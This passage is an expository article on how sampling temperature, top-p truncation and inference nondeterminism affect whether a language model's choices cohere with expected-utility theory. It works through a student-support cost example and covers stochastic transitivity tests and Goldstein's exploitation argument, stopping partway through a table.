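# Decision noise in language models: how sampling affects expected-utility coherence

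## Expected utility and how a language model produces a choice

Decision noise is variation in the action a language model chooses when given the same problem repeatedly. It arises because the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually uses these probabilities to draw one piece at random. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, an experimental study of how models play games of strategy, Foster (2026) points out that asking the same question several times will therefore yield different actions.

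Expected-utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. It describes a chooser with settled beliefs and preferences, so it is unclear how to apply the theory to a system that gives opposite recommendations from one run to the next.

### Belief, utility and best response

The expected utility of an act, in the definition given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes:

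$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\, U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability that outcome $o$ follows if the chooser does $A$, and $U(o)$ measures how much the chooser values that outcome. Utility need not be money. In Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 example, a ticket has a 50% chance of paying 20,000 ducats and a 50% chance of paying nothing. Buying it for 9,000 ducats can be sensible for a rich man but not for a pauper. Given a stated belief and stated payoffs, the best response is the action with the highest expected utility. If two actions tie for highest, either is a best response.

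The simplest interesting case is a yes/no decision in which the two possible mistakes carry different losses. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) built a test for small models from such cases. One concerns a 27-year-old student without a scholarship who has passed none of nine courses in two semesters. An adviser can offer academic support or withhold it. The loss is 100 if the adviser supports a student who would have stayed anyway, and 1,000 if the adviser withholds support and the student drops out.

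| | Student drops out | Student stays |
|---|---|---|
| Offer support | 0 | 100 |
| Hold back | 1,000 | 0 |

Write $p$ for the adviser's probability that the student drops out, $c_{FP}$ for the cost of a false positive (acting needlessly) and $c_{FN}$ for the cost of a false negative (failing to act). The expected costs are

$$L(\text{act}) = (1-p)\,c_{FP}, \qquad L(\text{hold}) = p\,c_{FN}.$$

Acting is at least as good when $(1-p)\,c_{FP} \le p\,c_{FN}$. Adding $p\,c_{FP}$ to both sides gives $c_{FP} \le p\,(c_{FP}+c_{FN})$, so the decision threshold is

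$$p^* = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

For the student this is 100/1,100, or about 0.091. At a belief of 0.30, support has an expected cost of 0.70 × 100 = 70, and holding back has an expected cost of 0.30 × 1,000 = 300. Support is therefore the best response, even though the student is more likely to stay than leave. Elkan (2001) makes the same point in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* with a banking example, in which it can be rational to refuse a large card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

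Regret is the expected value lost by not taking the best action. Here, the regret of holding back is 230, the difference between the two expected costs. Regret shrinks quickly near the threshold. At a belief of 0.10, the two costs are 90 and 100, so the regret of the wrong action is only 10, even though a count of wrong choices would give both mistakes equal weight.

Only the ratio of the costs matters for the threshold. Elkan notes that multiplying every cost by the same positive number leaves each optimal decision where it was, so costs of 1 and 10 would serve as well as 100 and 1,000. Medicine has long used the same rule. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate a model by the physicians Pauker and Kassirer in which a doctor should treat once the probability of disease passes $1/(1+B/H)$, where $B$ is the net benefit of treating a sick patient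 and $H$ the net harm of treating a healthy one. Put in 1,000 and 100 and the answer is again 0.091. (Real doctors can also order a test, and *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for that richer problem.)

The entries in the table are shortfalls from the better action in each column, and they need not match what the adviser pays. Suppose support costs 100 whoever receives it and always works, while an unprevented dropout costs 1,100. The shortfall from withholding support from a student who would drop out is then 1,000, because the adviser saves the 100. A tester who enters 1,100 as the cost of a miss gets a threshold of 0.083 and will mark some correct answers wrong. Elkan found a similar error in the cost table published with a widely used set of German loan data, where costs were measured from different baselines.

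A decision can be the best response to a belief even if the belief is inaccurate. If a model reports a 2% chance that this student drops out and then withholds support, its decision fits its forecast, even though the forecast looks terrible. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, draws a similar distinction between comparing a decision-maker's choices with an answer key and checking whether those choices cohere with one another as a stated standard requires. Outcomes are a poor substitute for either method, since a good decision can turn out badly. An adviser who believes a student has a 0.30 chance of dropping out should pay for support, even though the money will be wasted about seven times in ten if that belief is right.

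### The axioms behind the theory

Why should a chooser average utilities, and not, say, guard against the worst case? The best-known argument comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in the 1940s derived the rule from four conditions on preferences between lotteries, a lottery being any option that yields prizes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states them formally. In plain words:

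- Completeness: given any two options, the chooser either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then replacing A by B inside a lottery, with everything else unchanged, does not make the lottery worse.

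Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the chooser can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit. The theorem implies nothing about how the chooser works internally, and a system that never multiplies a probability by a utility can still satisfy the axioms. The axioms are useful for testing because preferences that break any one of them can't be represented as maximising the expected value of any utility function, however odd the chooser's tastes.

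The adviser's choice depends on the size of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. If a missed dropout had a utility of −150 instead of −1,000, the adviser would rank the four outcomes as before, but the threshold for support would rise to 0.40. At a belief of 0.30, holding back would then have a higher expected utility (−45) than support (−70).

People break the axioms too. The Allais paradox uses a draw from 100 numbered tickets. The first choice is between 2,400 dollars for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, 2,500 dollars on tickets 2 to 34 and 2,400 dollars on the rest. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Many people take the certain 2,400 dollars in the first case and the option with the 2,500 dollar prize in the second. This switch violates the independence axiom, because the change affected both options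 equally. People still disagree about whether switching is irrational. Fewer people defend cyclic preferences, because someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C seems willing to pay for a series of trades that leaves them with what they started with. Decision theorists call this a money pump.

The lotteries come with stated probabilities, but a chooser has to estimate the chance that a particular student drops out. In 1954 Leonard Savage extended the theory to choosers who must rely on their own beliefs. He showed that if their preferences satisfy a longer list of axioms, those preferences determine a unique probability function as well as a utility function. On Savage's approach, an observer infers beliefs from choices. With a language model, the observer can also ask for a probability and check whether the model's action is consistent with that probability. The probability a model reports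 when asked is its elicited belief.

Expected-utility theory is the prevailing account of how to choose means to one's ends, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four major challenges to it: infinite value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Only the last two seem likely to matter for a problem like the student's. A chooser who minded large losses more than proportionately would offer support at beliefs below 0.091 without breaking any of the four axioms, so scoring a model against 0.091 assumes that the stated costs are the utilities. Helzner argues that if someone takes expected utility as the standard, it is worth measuring how closely choices conform to it. He does not argue that it is the one correct theory, and his position is a sensible one to adopt here.

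### From logits to an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula named softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the notation of Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the probability of token $i$ after the text $x$ is

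$$P(i \mid x, \tau) = \frac{\exp(u_i(x)/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(u_j(x)/\tau)},$$

where $u_i(x)$ is the logit and $\tau$ is the temperature. (Economists will recognise a random utility model, a fixed score plus a random shock.)

Suppose a prompt describes the student and asks for one word, SUPPORT or HOLD. Each word is a single token, their logits are 2 and 1, and every other token scores too low to matter. At temperature 1, the model answers SUPPORT with probability 0.73. The probability rises to 0.88 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.62 at temperature 2. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the two logits, so logits of 12 and 11 would give the same figures. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1, and always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. As the temperature grows without limit, all tokens in the vocabulary approach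 equal probability, including the thousands that don't answer the question.

The softmax formula does not include the belief or the costs. They affect the choice only through what the model has learned to do with the prompt text, and a logit gap of 1 does not correspond to any fixed expected saving. If HOLD has the higher logit, greedy decoding will produce HOLD every time, at a regret of 230.

Most systems also cut off unlikely tokens before drawing. The common method is top-p truncation, or nucleus sampling. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* to stop models drifting into gibberish, which they traced to tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together get drawn too often. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value (this p is unrelated to the belief $p$), sets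 the other probabilities to zero and rescales those that remain. With the value at 0.95, a split of 0.73 to 0.27 is unchanged. If the split is 0.97 to 0.03, SUPPORT alone reaches 0.95, so HOLD is removed and the choice looks deterministic. A related method, top-k, keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens.

Researchers can set these values freely on models they run themselves. Foster ran three such models with truncation switched off and planned temperatures from 0.25 to 2, while Yamin and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. Commercial services allow less control, and testers who cannot turn the randomness off have to measure it. According to Anthropic's *Method* page, temperature defaults to 1.0 and ranges from 0.0 to 1.0, and results are not fully deterministic even at 0.0. The *Class* page in the same documentation states that models released after Claude Opus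 4.6 do not support setting top-p. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user's error message shows that a model rejected a temperature of 0.1 because it accepts only 1.

Many current models write reasoning text before they answer, and this changes where the randomness enters. Without reasoning, one draw settles the choice. With it, the model draws hundreds or thousands of tokens first, and each becomes part of the text that shapes the next. Writing $r$ for a possible stretch of reasoning, the probability of action $a$ is

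$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r).$$

The model might compare 70 with 300 in one run, making SUPPORT almost certain, but note in another that 0.30 is less than one half, making HOLD almost certain. The choice is still random even though the last token is nearly certain in each run, so the logits at the final step no longer show how often the model would choose each action. Summing over all possible reasoning texts is infeasible, so in practice the tester runs the prompt many times and counts the choices.

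### When the runs disagree

In 100 runs of the student's case, a model might report a belief of 0.30 every time but recommend support in 80 runs and holding back in 20. Each of those 20 runs loses 230 in expected value, but taking the majority answer would remove the errors because the usual choice is right. If the model reported the same belief but recommended holding back in all 100 runs, there would be no decision noise, but every run would be wrong and averaging would not help. The reported belief could also vary, from 0.06 on some runs to 0.14 on others, with the recommendation changing when the belief crosses the threshold. The recommendations would then disagree, although each would be the best response to the belief reported with it.

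We cannot distinguish the first case from the third by counting actions, and we cannot identify any of the cases from a single run. Yamin and colleagues found that when six small models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the belief given in the same response. The answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the contradiction may be noise, which averaging or a lower temperature would remove, and some may be incoherence, which would remain.

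## How temperature and sampling add noise to a choice

The number of contradictions that Yamin and colleagues counted depends on their sampling settings as well as on the models. They sampled at temperature 0.7, and the same questions put to the same models at temperature 1 could well have produced a different number. The first task in a coherence test is therefore to fix the decoding settings (the rules for turning a model's scores into text) and report them with the results.

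The right settings depend on what the tester wants to know. Someone who plans to run an advising service at temperature 1 should test at temperature 1, because students will receive answers sampled at that setting. Someone who wants to know which action the model scores highest should remove as much randomness as possible, or read the scores directly. Buchanan and Foster read the scores where they could, recording the logits of seven open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They sampled repeatedly from five commercial models. They fixed temperature and top-p at 1 throughout, which leaves the logits on their original scale and excludes no tokens.

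### Softmax as a random utility model

Buchanan and Foster show that sampling a single answer token from a softmax is exactly a random utility model, the fixed score plus random shock that economists use to describe noisy human choice. Suppose that before each choice every token $i$ receives a random bonus $\varepsilon_i$, and that the software then picks the token with the highest total

$$U_i = u_i(x) + \tau\,\varepsilon_i,$$

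where $u_i(x)$ is the logit and $\tau$ the temperature. The bonuses are independent, and each follows the standard Gumbel distribution, under which the probability of a value below $z$ is $\exp(-e^{-z})$. (The Gumbel is a lopsided bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1.28. Hydrologists use it for extremes such as the year's highest flood.)

Say token $i$ has drawn the bonus $\varepsilon$. It beats token $j$ if $\varepsilon_j < \varepsilon + (u_i-u_j)/\tau$, which happens with probability $\exp(-e^{-\varepsilon}e^{(u_j-u_i)/\tau})$. Since the bonuses are independent, the probability of beating every rival is the product of these terms. Averaging that product over $\varepsilon$, whose density is $e^{-\varepsilon}\exp(-e^{-\varepsilon})$, gives

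$$P(i) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\varepsilon}\exp\!\left(-e^{-\varepsilon}S_i\right)d\varepsilon, \qquad S_i=\sum_{j} e^{(u_j-u_i)/\tau}.$$

The sum runs over all tokens including $i$ itself, which contributes 1. Substituting $t=e^{-\varepsilon}$ turns the integral into $\int_0^\infty e^{-tS_i}dt = 1/S_i$, and multiplying top and bottom by $e^{u_i/\tau}$ gives the softmax formula. When only two answers matter and the logit gap between them is $g$, the leading answer has probability

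$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g/\tau}}.$$

The equivalence concerns the probabilities, and the sampler need not actually add bonuses. It is still useful because the noise enters at one known step. An economist has to infer people's utilities from their choices, under an assumed distribution of shocks. With an open-weight model, the tester can read the fixed part from a single pass through the network and set the size of the shock directly.

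"Utility" has only a formal meaning here, though, because the logits need not follow the costs of the decision. If HOLD is the worse action but a model gives it a higher logit than SUPPORT, the model still maximises random utility while picking the worse action most of the time. Buchanan and Foster use a separate set of axiom tests to examine whether the logits behave like one stable set of preferences from prompt to prompt.

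A temperature of 1 also doesn't produce the same amount of noise in every model. Buchanan and Foster write the logit as $\kappa$ times a utility index, plus a constant shared by all options, and they estimate $\kappa$ from choices between investment portfolios. Their estimates ranged from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Gemma 4 31B. At temperature 1, if one of two options were better by one unit on that index, the first model would choose it with probability 0.51 and the second with probability 0.81. Choice frequencies depend only on the ratio $\kappa/\tau$, so a tester who sees only choices and doesn't know the temperature $\tau$ cannot tell whether a model has weakly separated scores or a noisy sampler.

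### Temperature and the student's case

At a belief of 0.30 that the student will drop out, choosing HOLD has a regret of 230, so the expected regret is 230 times the probability of choosing HOLD. The table gives the expected regret for a logit gap of 1, both when SUPPORT, the best response, has the higher logit and when HOLD does.

| Temperature | Gap of 1 for SUPPORT: probability of support | Expected regret | Gap of 1 for HOLD: probability of support | Expected regret |
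|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 87 | 0.38 | 143 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 62 | 0.27 | 168 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 44 | 0.19 | 186 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 1.5 | 0.01 | 228 |
| towards 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 230 |

Temperature rescales the gap but never changes its sign. When the gap favours the right action, the errors are decision noise, and lowering the temperature removes nearly all of them. Lowering it when the gap favours the wrong action removes the occasional correct answers, which are the noise in that case. Very high temperatures push both cases towards an equal chance of either word, with a regret of 115, before other words in the vocabulary start to take up much of the probability.

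A set of cases usually contains both kinds of case. Imagine 100 students with the same belief and costs, of whom 80 have a gap of 1 in favour of support and 20 have a gap of 1 against it. Average regret falls from about 83 at temperature 1 to 46 as the temperature approaches zero, where the model makes the wrong choice for those 20 students every time. The remaining 46 is systematic incoherence, which lowering the temperature further will not reduce. A tester who saw only the fall in regret might mistake it for an improvement in coherence. In real models the gap varies between cases, so the curve of regret against temperature has to be measured by testing the model at a range of temperatures.

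### Truncation can hide the noise

Top-p truncation removes the least likely tokens before the draw, which can make a choice between two words deterministic. With top-p at 0.95 and temperature at 1, a logit gap of 3 gives the leading word a probability of 0.953. This exceeds 0.95, so the software discards the other word and always picks the leading one. A gap of 2 gives the leading word a probability of only 0.881, so the software keeps both words and their odds don't change. The choice becomes deterministic once the gap reaches $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.94.

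If the gap of 3 favours support, the model would hold back in 4.7% of runs without truncation, for an expected regret of about 11, and would never hold back with it. If the gap favours holding back, truncation removes the 4.7% of runs that would have been right, and the expected regret rises from 219 to 230. Truncation therefore acts much like a lower temperature when preferences are clear and has no effect when they are weak.

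The two settings also interact. If the software divides by the temperature before truncating, the cut-off is $2.94\tau$, which is 2.06 at the temperature of 0.7 that Yamin and colleagues used. If it truncates first, the cut-off stays at 2.94. When a paper reports "temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95" without naming the software, readers can't tell which cut-off applies.

Truncation also breaks the random utility result. A Gumbel bonus can be arbitrarily large, so every token with a finite logit should have some chance of being sampled, but truncation gives some tokens no chance. Buchanan and Foster set top-p to 1 for this reason. A tester who ignored the problem and fitted a random utility model to unanimous choices would get an infinite estimate of the gap, even though the true gap might be 3.

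### When the model reasons first

The discussion so far assumes that a single sampled token determines the choice. Buchanan and Foster ensured this by using only models that answer without reasoning and asking for a single letter, a procedure they compare to fast, intuitive judgement in people. When a model reasons first, the choice probability becomes an average over the possible reasoning texts, and temperature affects it differently.

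Suppose four-fifths of the texts are almost certain to end in SUPPORT and the rest are almost certain to end in HOLD, giving an expected regret of about 46. Lowering the temperature for the final word alone changes almost nothing, because that word is already nearly certain in every run.

Lowering the temperature for the whole text can make the choice worse. Suppose the reasoning can open in three ways, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 at temperature 1, and the first opening always leads to HOLD while the other two always lead to SUPPORT. At temperature 1 the model supports the student 60% of the time, so a majority vote over many runs gives the right answer. At temperature 0.2 the first opening has a probability of 0.68, and the expected regret rises from 92 to 156. Greedy decoding always follows the first opening and so always chooses HOLD. The greedy choice is also the most frequent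 one when the model answers with a single token, but it may not be when the model reasons first. A tester therefore can't assume that a run at temperature zero shows the model's most frequent choice at temperature 1.

Smolin and Wilder (2026) provide the most direct evidence of how much of the variation comes from the reasoning. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* mainly tests whether one hidden degree of belief can predict a model's answers to many different prompts, but it also includes a branching experiment. The experiment used cases from three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, guessing who is the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked the model to reason about the uncertain fact without telling it to commit to a number, and sampled several independent pieces of reasoning. They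 then asked for a numerical probability after each piece of reasoning and sampled several separate answers. They collected 750 responses for each model in each domain, 25 for each of 30 cases.

If the choice of reasoning text didn't matter, answers that shared a text would be no more alike than answers that didn't. In fact they clustered. Smolin and Wilder measured the clustering with the intraclass correlation,

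$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between reasoning texts for the same case and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ the variance among answers that follow the same text. The typical value was around 0.5, so about half of the variation in stated probabilities within a case came from which reasoning the model happened to write.

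This distinction affects how a tester should average answers. Suppose the stated probabilities for one student have a standard deviation of 0.10, with the variance split evenly between differences in the reasoning text and differences in the answers that follow the same text. Averaging 25 answers after a single reasoning text reduces only the second kind of variation, so the average still has a standard deviation of about 0.072. Averaging 25 answers that each follow fresh reasoning reduces both, and the standard deviation falls to 0.02. If the student's average stated probability is 0.12 and the decision threshold is 0.091, the measured average would fall on the wrong side of the threshold quite often with the first procedure and rarely with the second.

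The reasoning text also affects decisions. Smolin and Wilder collected three probability reports and 13 decisions after each reasoning text, then used the reports to predict the decisions and the decisions to predict the reports. Predictions generally improved, sometimes by a lot, when the reports and decisions followed the same text. Those that followed different texts still predicted each other to some extent, so part of the model's belief stays the same across runs. A tester who elicits a belief in one run and an action in another may therefore record a contradiction even though each run is consistent on its own.

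The experiment covered only two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, and neither is among the strongest of late 2026. The researchers prompted the models to reason and did not ask for a number at that stage, whereas newer models reason at length by default. Reasoning may well account for a larger share of the noise in those models, since reasoning that ends with an explicit calculation leaves the answer little room to vary, but the experiment didn't measure this.

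### Variation at temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, yet the same prompt can produce different text on different runs because of rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions, which can vary between runs. For example, $(10^{20} + 0.1) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $(10^{20} - 10^{20}) + 0.1$ gives 0.1.

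In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He traced the variation in a model's output for the same input to batching. A common explanation is that the many parallel processors on a graphics chip may finish in an unpredictable order, but when He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a chip, the results were identical to the last digit. A server processes many users' requests together, and its software chooses an order of additions to suit the size of the batch. That size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can see or control. Changing the order of additions slightly changes the results. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that these differences carry through the layers of the network and from one token to the next, until some of them change the output.

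To measure the size of the effect, he gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When he replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower, and a test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. By 2026 the makers of serving software had begun to adopt such routines, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026).

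A one-word choice is much more stable than the wording of a biography, so 80 different wordings do not imply the same variation in decisions. Rounding flips the greedy choice only when the top two scores are nearly equal (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026). Suppose rounding shifts a logit gap by 0.01. If the gap is 1, greedy decoding gives the same answer, and at temperature 1 the probability of support moves by only 0.002. If the gap is 0.005, the same shift can reverse the greedy answer. Nearly equal logits do not imply nearly equal expected costs, so the reversal could still cost 230.

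Rounding differences have many more chances to change the output when a model reasons at length, because a near-tie at any one of thousands of tokens can change the text that follows. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* cites work by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which the batch size, the type and number of chips, and the numerical precision each changed the answers and accuracy of reasoning models under greedy decoding. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that small shifts in token probabilities can also alter text sampled at higher temperatures, though for a one-token choice the ordinary sampling noise will usually be much larger than their effect.

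Fixing the seed, the number that starts the software's random number generator, makes the sampler repeat its draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes this from making the arithmetic identical, which requires routines whose results don't depend on the batch size. A fixed seed helps reproduce a particular run but is a poor way to measure decision noise, since 100 runs with the same seed may amount to a single draw repeated 100 times. The tester should vary the seed and record each value. Testing on a quiet server can also understate the noise, because runs that always share the same batch size will agree more closely than runs under ordinary load.

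### Services that fix or hide the settings

Much of this control is no longer available for the strongest commercial models. Anthropic rejects any request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave all three out. On those models reasoning is always on, and the service returns an error if a developer tries to write the start of the model's answer or force it to use a particular tool. These restrictions rule out a one-token test like Buchanan and Foster's, since the model may reason before it names a letter.

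OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists reasoning effort settings from low to max, with no option to switch reasoning off. LiteLLM, which passes requests to many companies' models, warns that OpenAI rejects GPT-6 Astra requests that set a temperature. Token probabilities are also hard to get. According to an error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the service does not provide them for reasoning models, although one user in the thread got some from GPT-5.1.

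When a service rejects a request that sets the temperature, the tester at least knows that the setting had no effect. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts a temperature and ignores it, so a tester could report "temperature zero" for answers sampled at the service's own setting. A simple check is to ask for a random number between 1 and 100 many times at the lowest and highest temperatures allowed. If the spread of answers is the same, the setting probably does nothing.

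Reasoning effort has become the main setting that testers can still change, and it affects which reasoning texts the model is likely to write. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 runs at high effort by default and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium, so testers who leave effort unset compare the two models under different conditions. A useful report gives the exact model version, the date, the effort level, the output length limit, the number of runs, and which sampling settings the service controlled.

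A tester without access to the logits or the temperature has only counts from repeated runs, each in a fresh conversation, and these are less precise than they look. If a model supports the student with probability 0.80, the share in 100 runs has a standard error of 0.04. In the student's case, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.81, and a tester needs nearly 500 runs at each temperature for a reasonable chance of detecting the difference. Even 100 unanimous runs are compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, or an expected regret of about 7.

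## When a random choice counts as incoherent

A model that supports the student in 80 of 100 runs and holds back in the other 20 may count as incoherent under one tester's standard but not another's. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, point out that the transitivity axiom is deterministic, which makes it hard to compare with choices that vary from run to run. Economists face the same difficulty with people. *Deliberately Stochastic* describes three explanations for why a person might answer the same question differently: their preferences changed, their preferences were stable but they made a mistake, or they randomised on purpose.

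### Randomising only between ties

Under a strict reading of expected-utility theory, a chooser may randomise only between options that tie for best. Someone who takes option A with probability $q$ and option B otherwise gets

$$q\,EU(A) + (1-q)\,EU(B),$$

which is a weighted average and so can't exceed the larger of the two expected utilities. In the student's case, a 20% chance of holding back has an expected regret of 46 and brings nothing in return. Icard (2021), in *Why Be Random?*, finds this argument persuasive as far as it goes, and Icard quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who found it hard to accept that serious people would settle important matters by flipping a coin. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, looks for ways to justify choosing at random and concludes that all of them are hard to sustain without awkward consequences. The strict standard also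 fits how people use these systems. A student gets one answer, and an adviser who receives HOLD gains nothing from the fact that most other runs would have said SUPPORT.

The main objection is that few people meet this standard. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen gave people four kinds of decision problem, repeating each problem twenty times. They found that 52% of the subjects varied their answers in all four kinds, and only 17% never varied them. According to Icard, the usual defence of random choice is that a chooser with limited resources may not be able to spare the effort of working out the best option. That defence seems weak in the student's case, because the calculation takes only two multiplications.

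The strict standard is also hard to apply without known payoffs. A chooser who splits 80 to 20 between two holidays could be indifferent between them, in which case the standard allows any split. One check is to add a small bonus to one option. A chooser who was indifferent should then pick that option every time.

### Fitting a coherent chooser with noise

Stochastic standards apply to the choice probabilities. Write $P_{AB}$ for the probability of choosing A when the options are A and B. Weak stochastic transitivity requires, for any three options,

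$$P_{AB}\ge \tfrac12 \ \text{ and } \ P_{BC}\ge \tfrac12 \ \Rightarrow\ P_{AC}\ge \tfrac12 .$$

In other words, the majority choices must form a ranking. Song and colleagues note that this holds exactly when some utility function gives A at least as much utility as B whenever $P_{AB}\ge\frac12$. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds a stricter version in which the chooser must follow a single ranking with probability at least 0.9 on every pair.

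The mixture model of transitive preferences allows the ranking itself to change. The chooser holds a collection of transitive orders, draws order $T$ with probability $\theta(T)$ and follows it, so that

$$P_{AB}=\sum_{T:\,A \text{ above } B}\theta(T).$$

Any order that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C. Orders of that kind have a total probability of at least $P_{AB}+P_{BC}-1$, which gives a testable condition:

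$$P_{AB}+P_{BC}-P_{AC}\le 1 .$$

With up to five options, this condition on every triple is all the model implies. Larger sets bring further conditions.

Wasson and colleagues show with two examples that neither standard implies the other. A chooser who always takes A over B and B over C, but splits evenly between A and C, satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but violates the mixture model, because 1 + 1 − 0.5 exceeds 1. If the probabilities are instead 0.6 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.4 for A over C, a mixture of orders can produce them, but the majority choices form a cycle, which violates weak stochastic transitivity.

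Even a chooser with a perfectly fixed order will sometimes go round in a circle. Suppose the order is A, B, C and the chooser picks the better of each pair with probability 0.9, independently each time. A tester who draws one choice per pair sees A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. The opposite cycle has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, so 9% of triples form a cycle. With an error rate of $e$ the total is

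$$e(1-e)^2+e^2(1-e)=e(1-e),$$

which reaches 25% when the chooser flips a coin. Five options contain ten triples, so a single pass through every pair would turn up 0.9 cycles on average from a chooser whose ranking never moves. Taking the majority of five draws for each pair brings the rate below 1% per triple.

The 9% figure assumes that the chooser confuses A with C as often as it confuses neighbours. A softmax chooser with the same 0.9 probability for neighbours would choose A over C with probability 0.988, and only 2% of its triples would be cycles. The cycle rate also depends on how the tester collects the answers. A chooser who holds the order A, B, C nine times in ten and the reverse order otherwise has the same pair probabilities as the error-prone chooser. They never cycle if they keep one order for all three questions, but they cycle 9% of the time if they draw a new order for each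 question. A tester therefore can't distinguish mistakes from changes of mind using pair frequencies alone.

Neither transitivity standard involves beliefs or the size of the stakes. The perturbed utility maximiser does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, define it as a chooser whose action probabilities $q$ satisfy

$$q=\arg\max_{\lambda}\left\{\sum_a \lambda_a \sum_{s} P(s)\,u(a,s)\;-\;C(\lambda)\right\}.$$

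Here $\lambda$ is a candidate list of action probabilities, $P(s)$ is the probability the chooser assigns to state $s$, and $C$ is a strictly convex penalty that typically discourages committing fully to one action. If $C$ is a constant $\eta$ times $\sum_a\lambda_a\log\lambda_a$, the choice probabilities are a softmax over expected utilities with temperature $\eta$. Random utility models are also special cases, as is a chooser who weighs expected utility against departing from a default behavior. Developers train many language models in a similar way.

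With $\eta = 100$ in the student's case, the chooser offers support with probability 0.91 at a belief of 0.30. The probability falls to 0.52 at a belief of 0.10, where the two options have nearly equal expected losses, and to 0.39 at 0.05, where holding back is better. Mistakes become common only where they add little expected loss, so this is a reasonable model of a careful but imprecise decision-maker.

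The definition allows the utility to depend on the action and the state but not on the wording of the case. If it could also depend on the wording, any behaviour would satisfy the definition, since one could assign a utility of 1 to whatever the model did. Yamin and colleagues use the definition to derive tests that don't require knowing the utilities.

### Goldstein's argument from exploitation

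The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that no amount of scaling will make a next-word predictor coherent, because anyone who trades with it can take its money. He uses two kinds of exploitation. A Dutch book exploits incoherent beliefs through a set of bets that are each fair by the chooser's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss. A money pump, the costly round of trades described earlier, exploits cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz explains that neither requires the exploiter to know anything the victim doesn't.

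Goldstein applies his argument to both greedy decoding and sampling. He assumes that an ideally rational model is semantically coherent, meaning that its token probabilities follow what sentences mean. Its probability of answering "yes" to "Is A true?" should equal its probability of answering "no" to "Is A not true?", for example. His other premise is that the model is uncertain, so that it spreads its probability over several views of how likely things are. Suppose A and B can't both happen, and the model divides its probability among three views:

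| Probability the model gives the view | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

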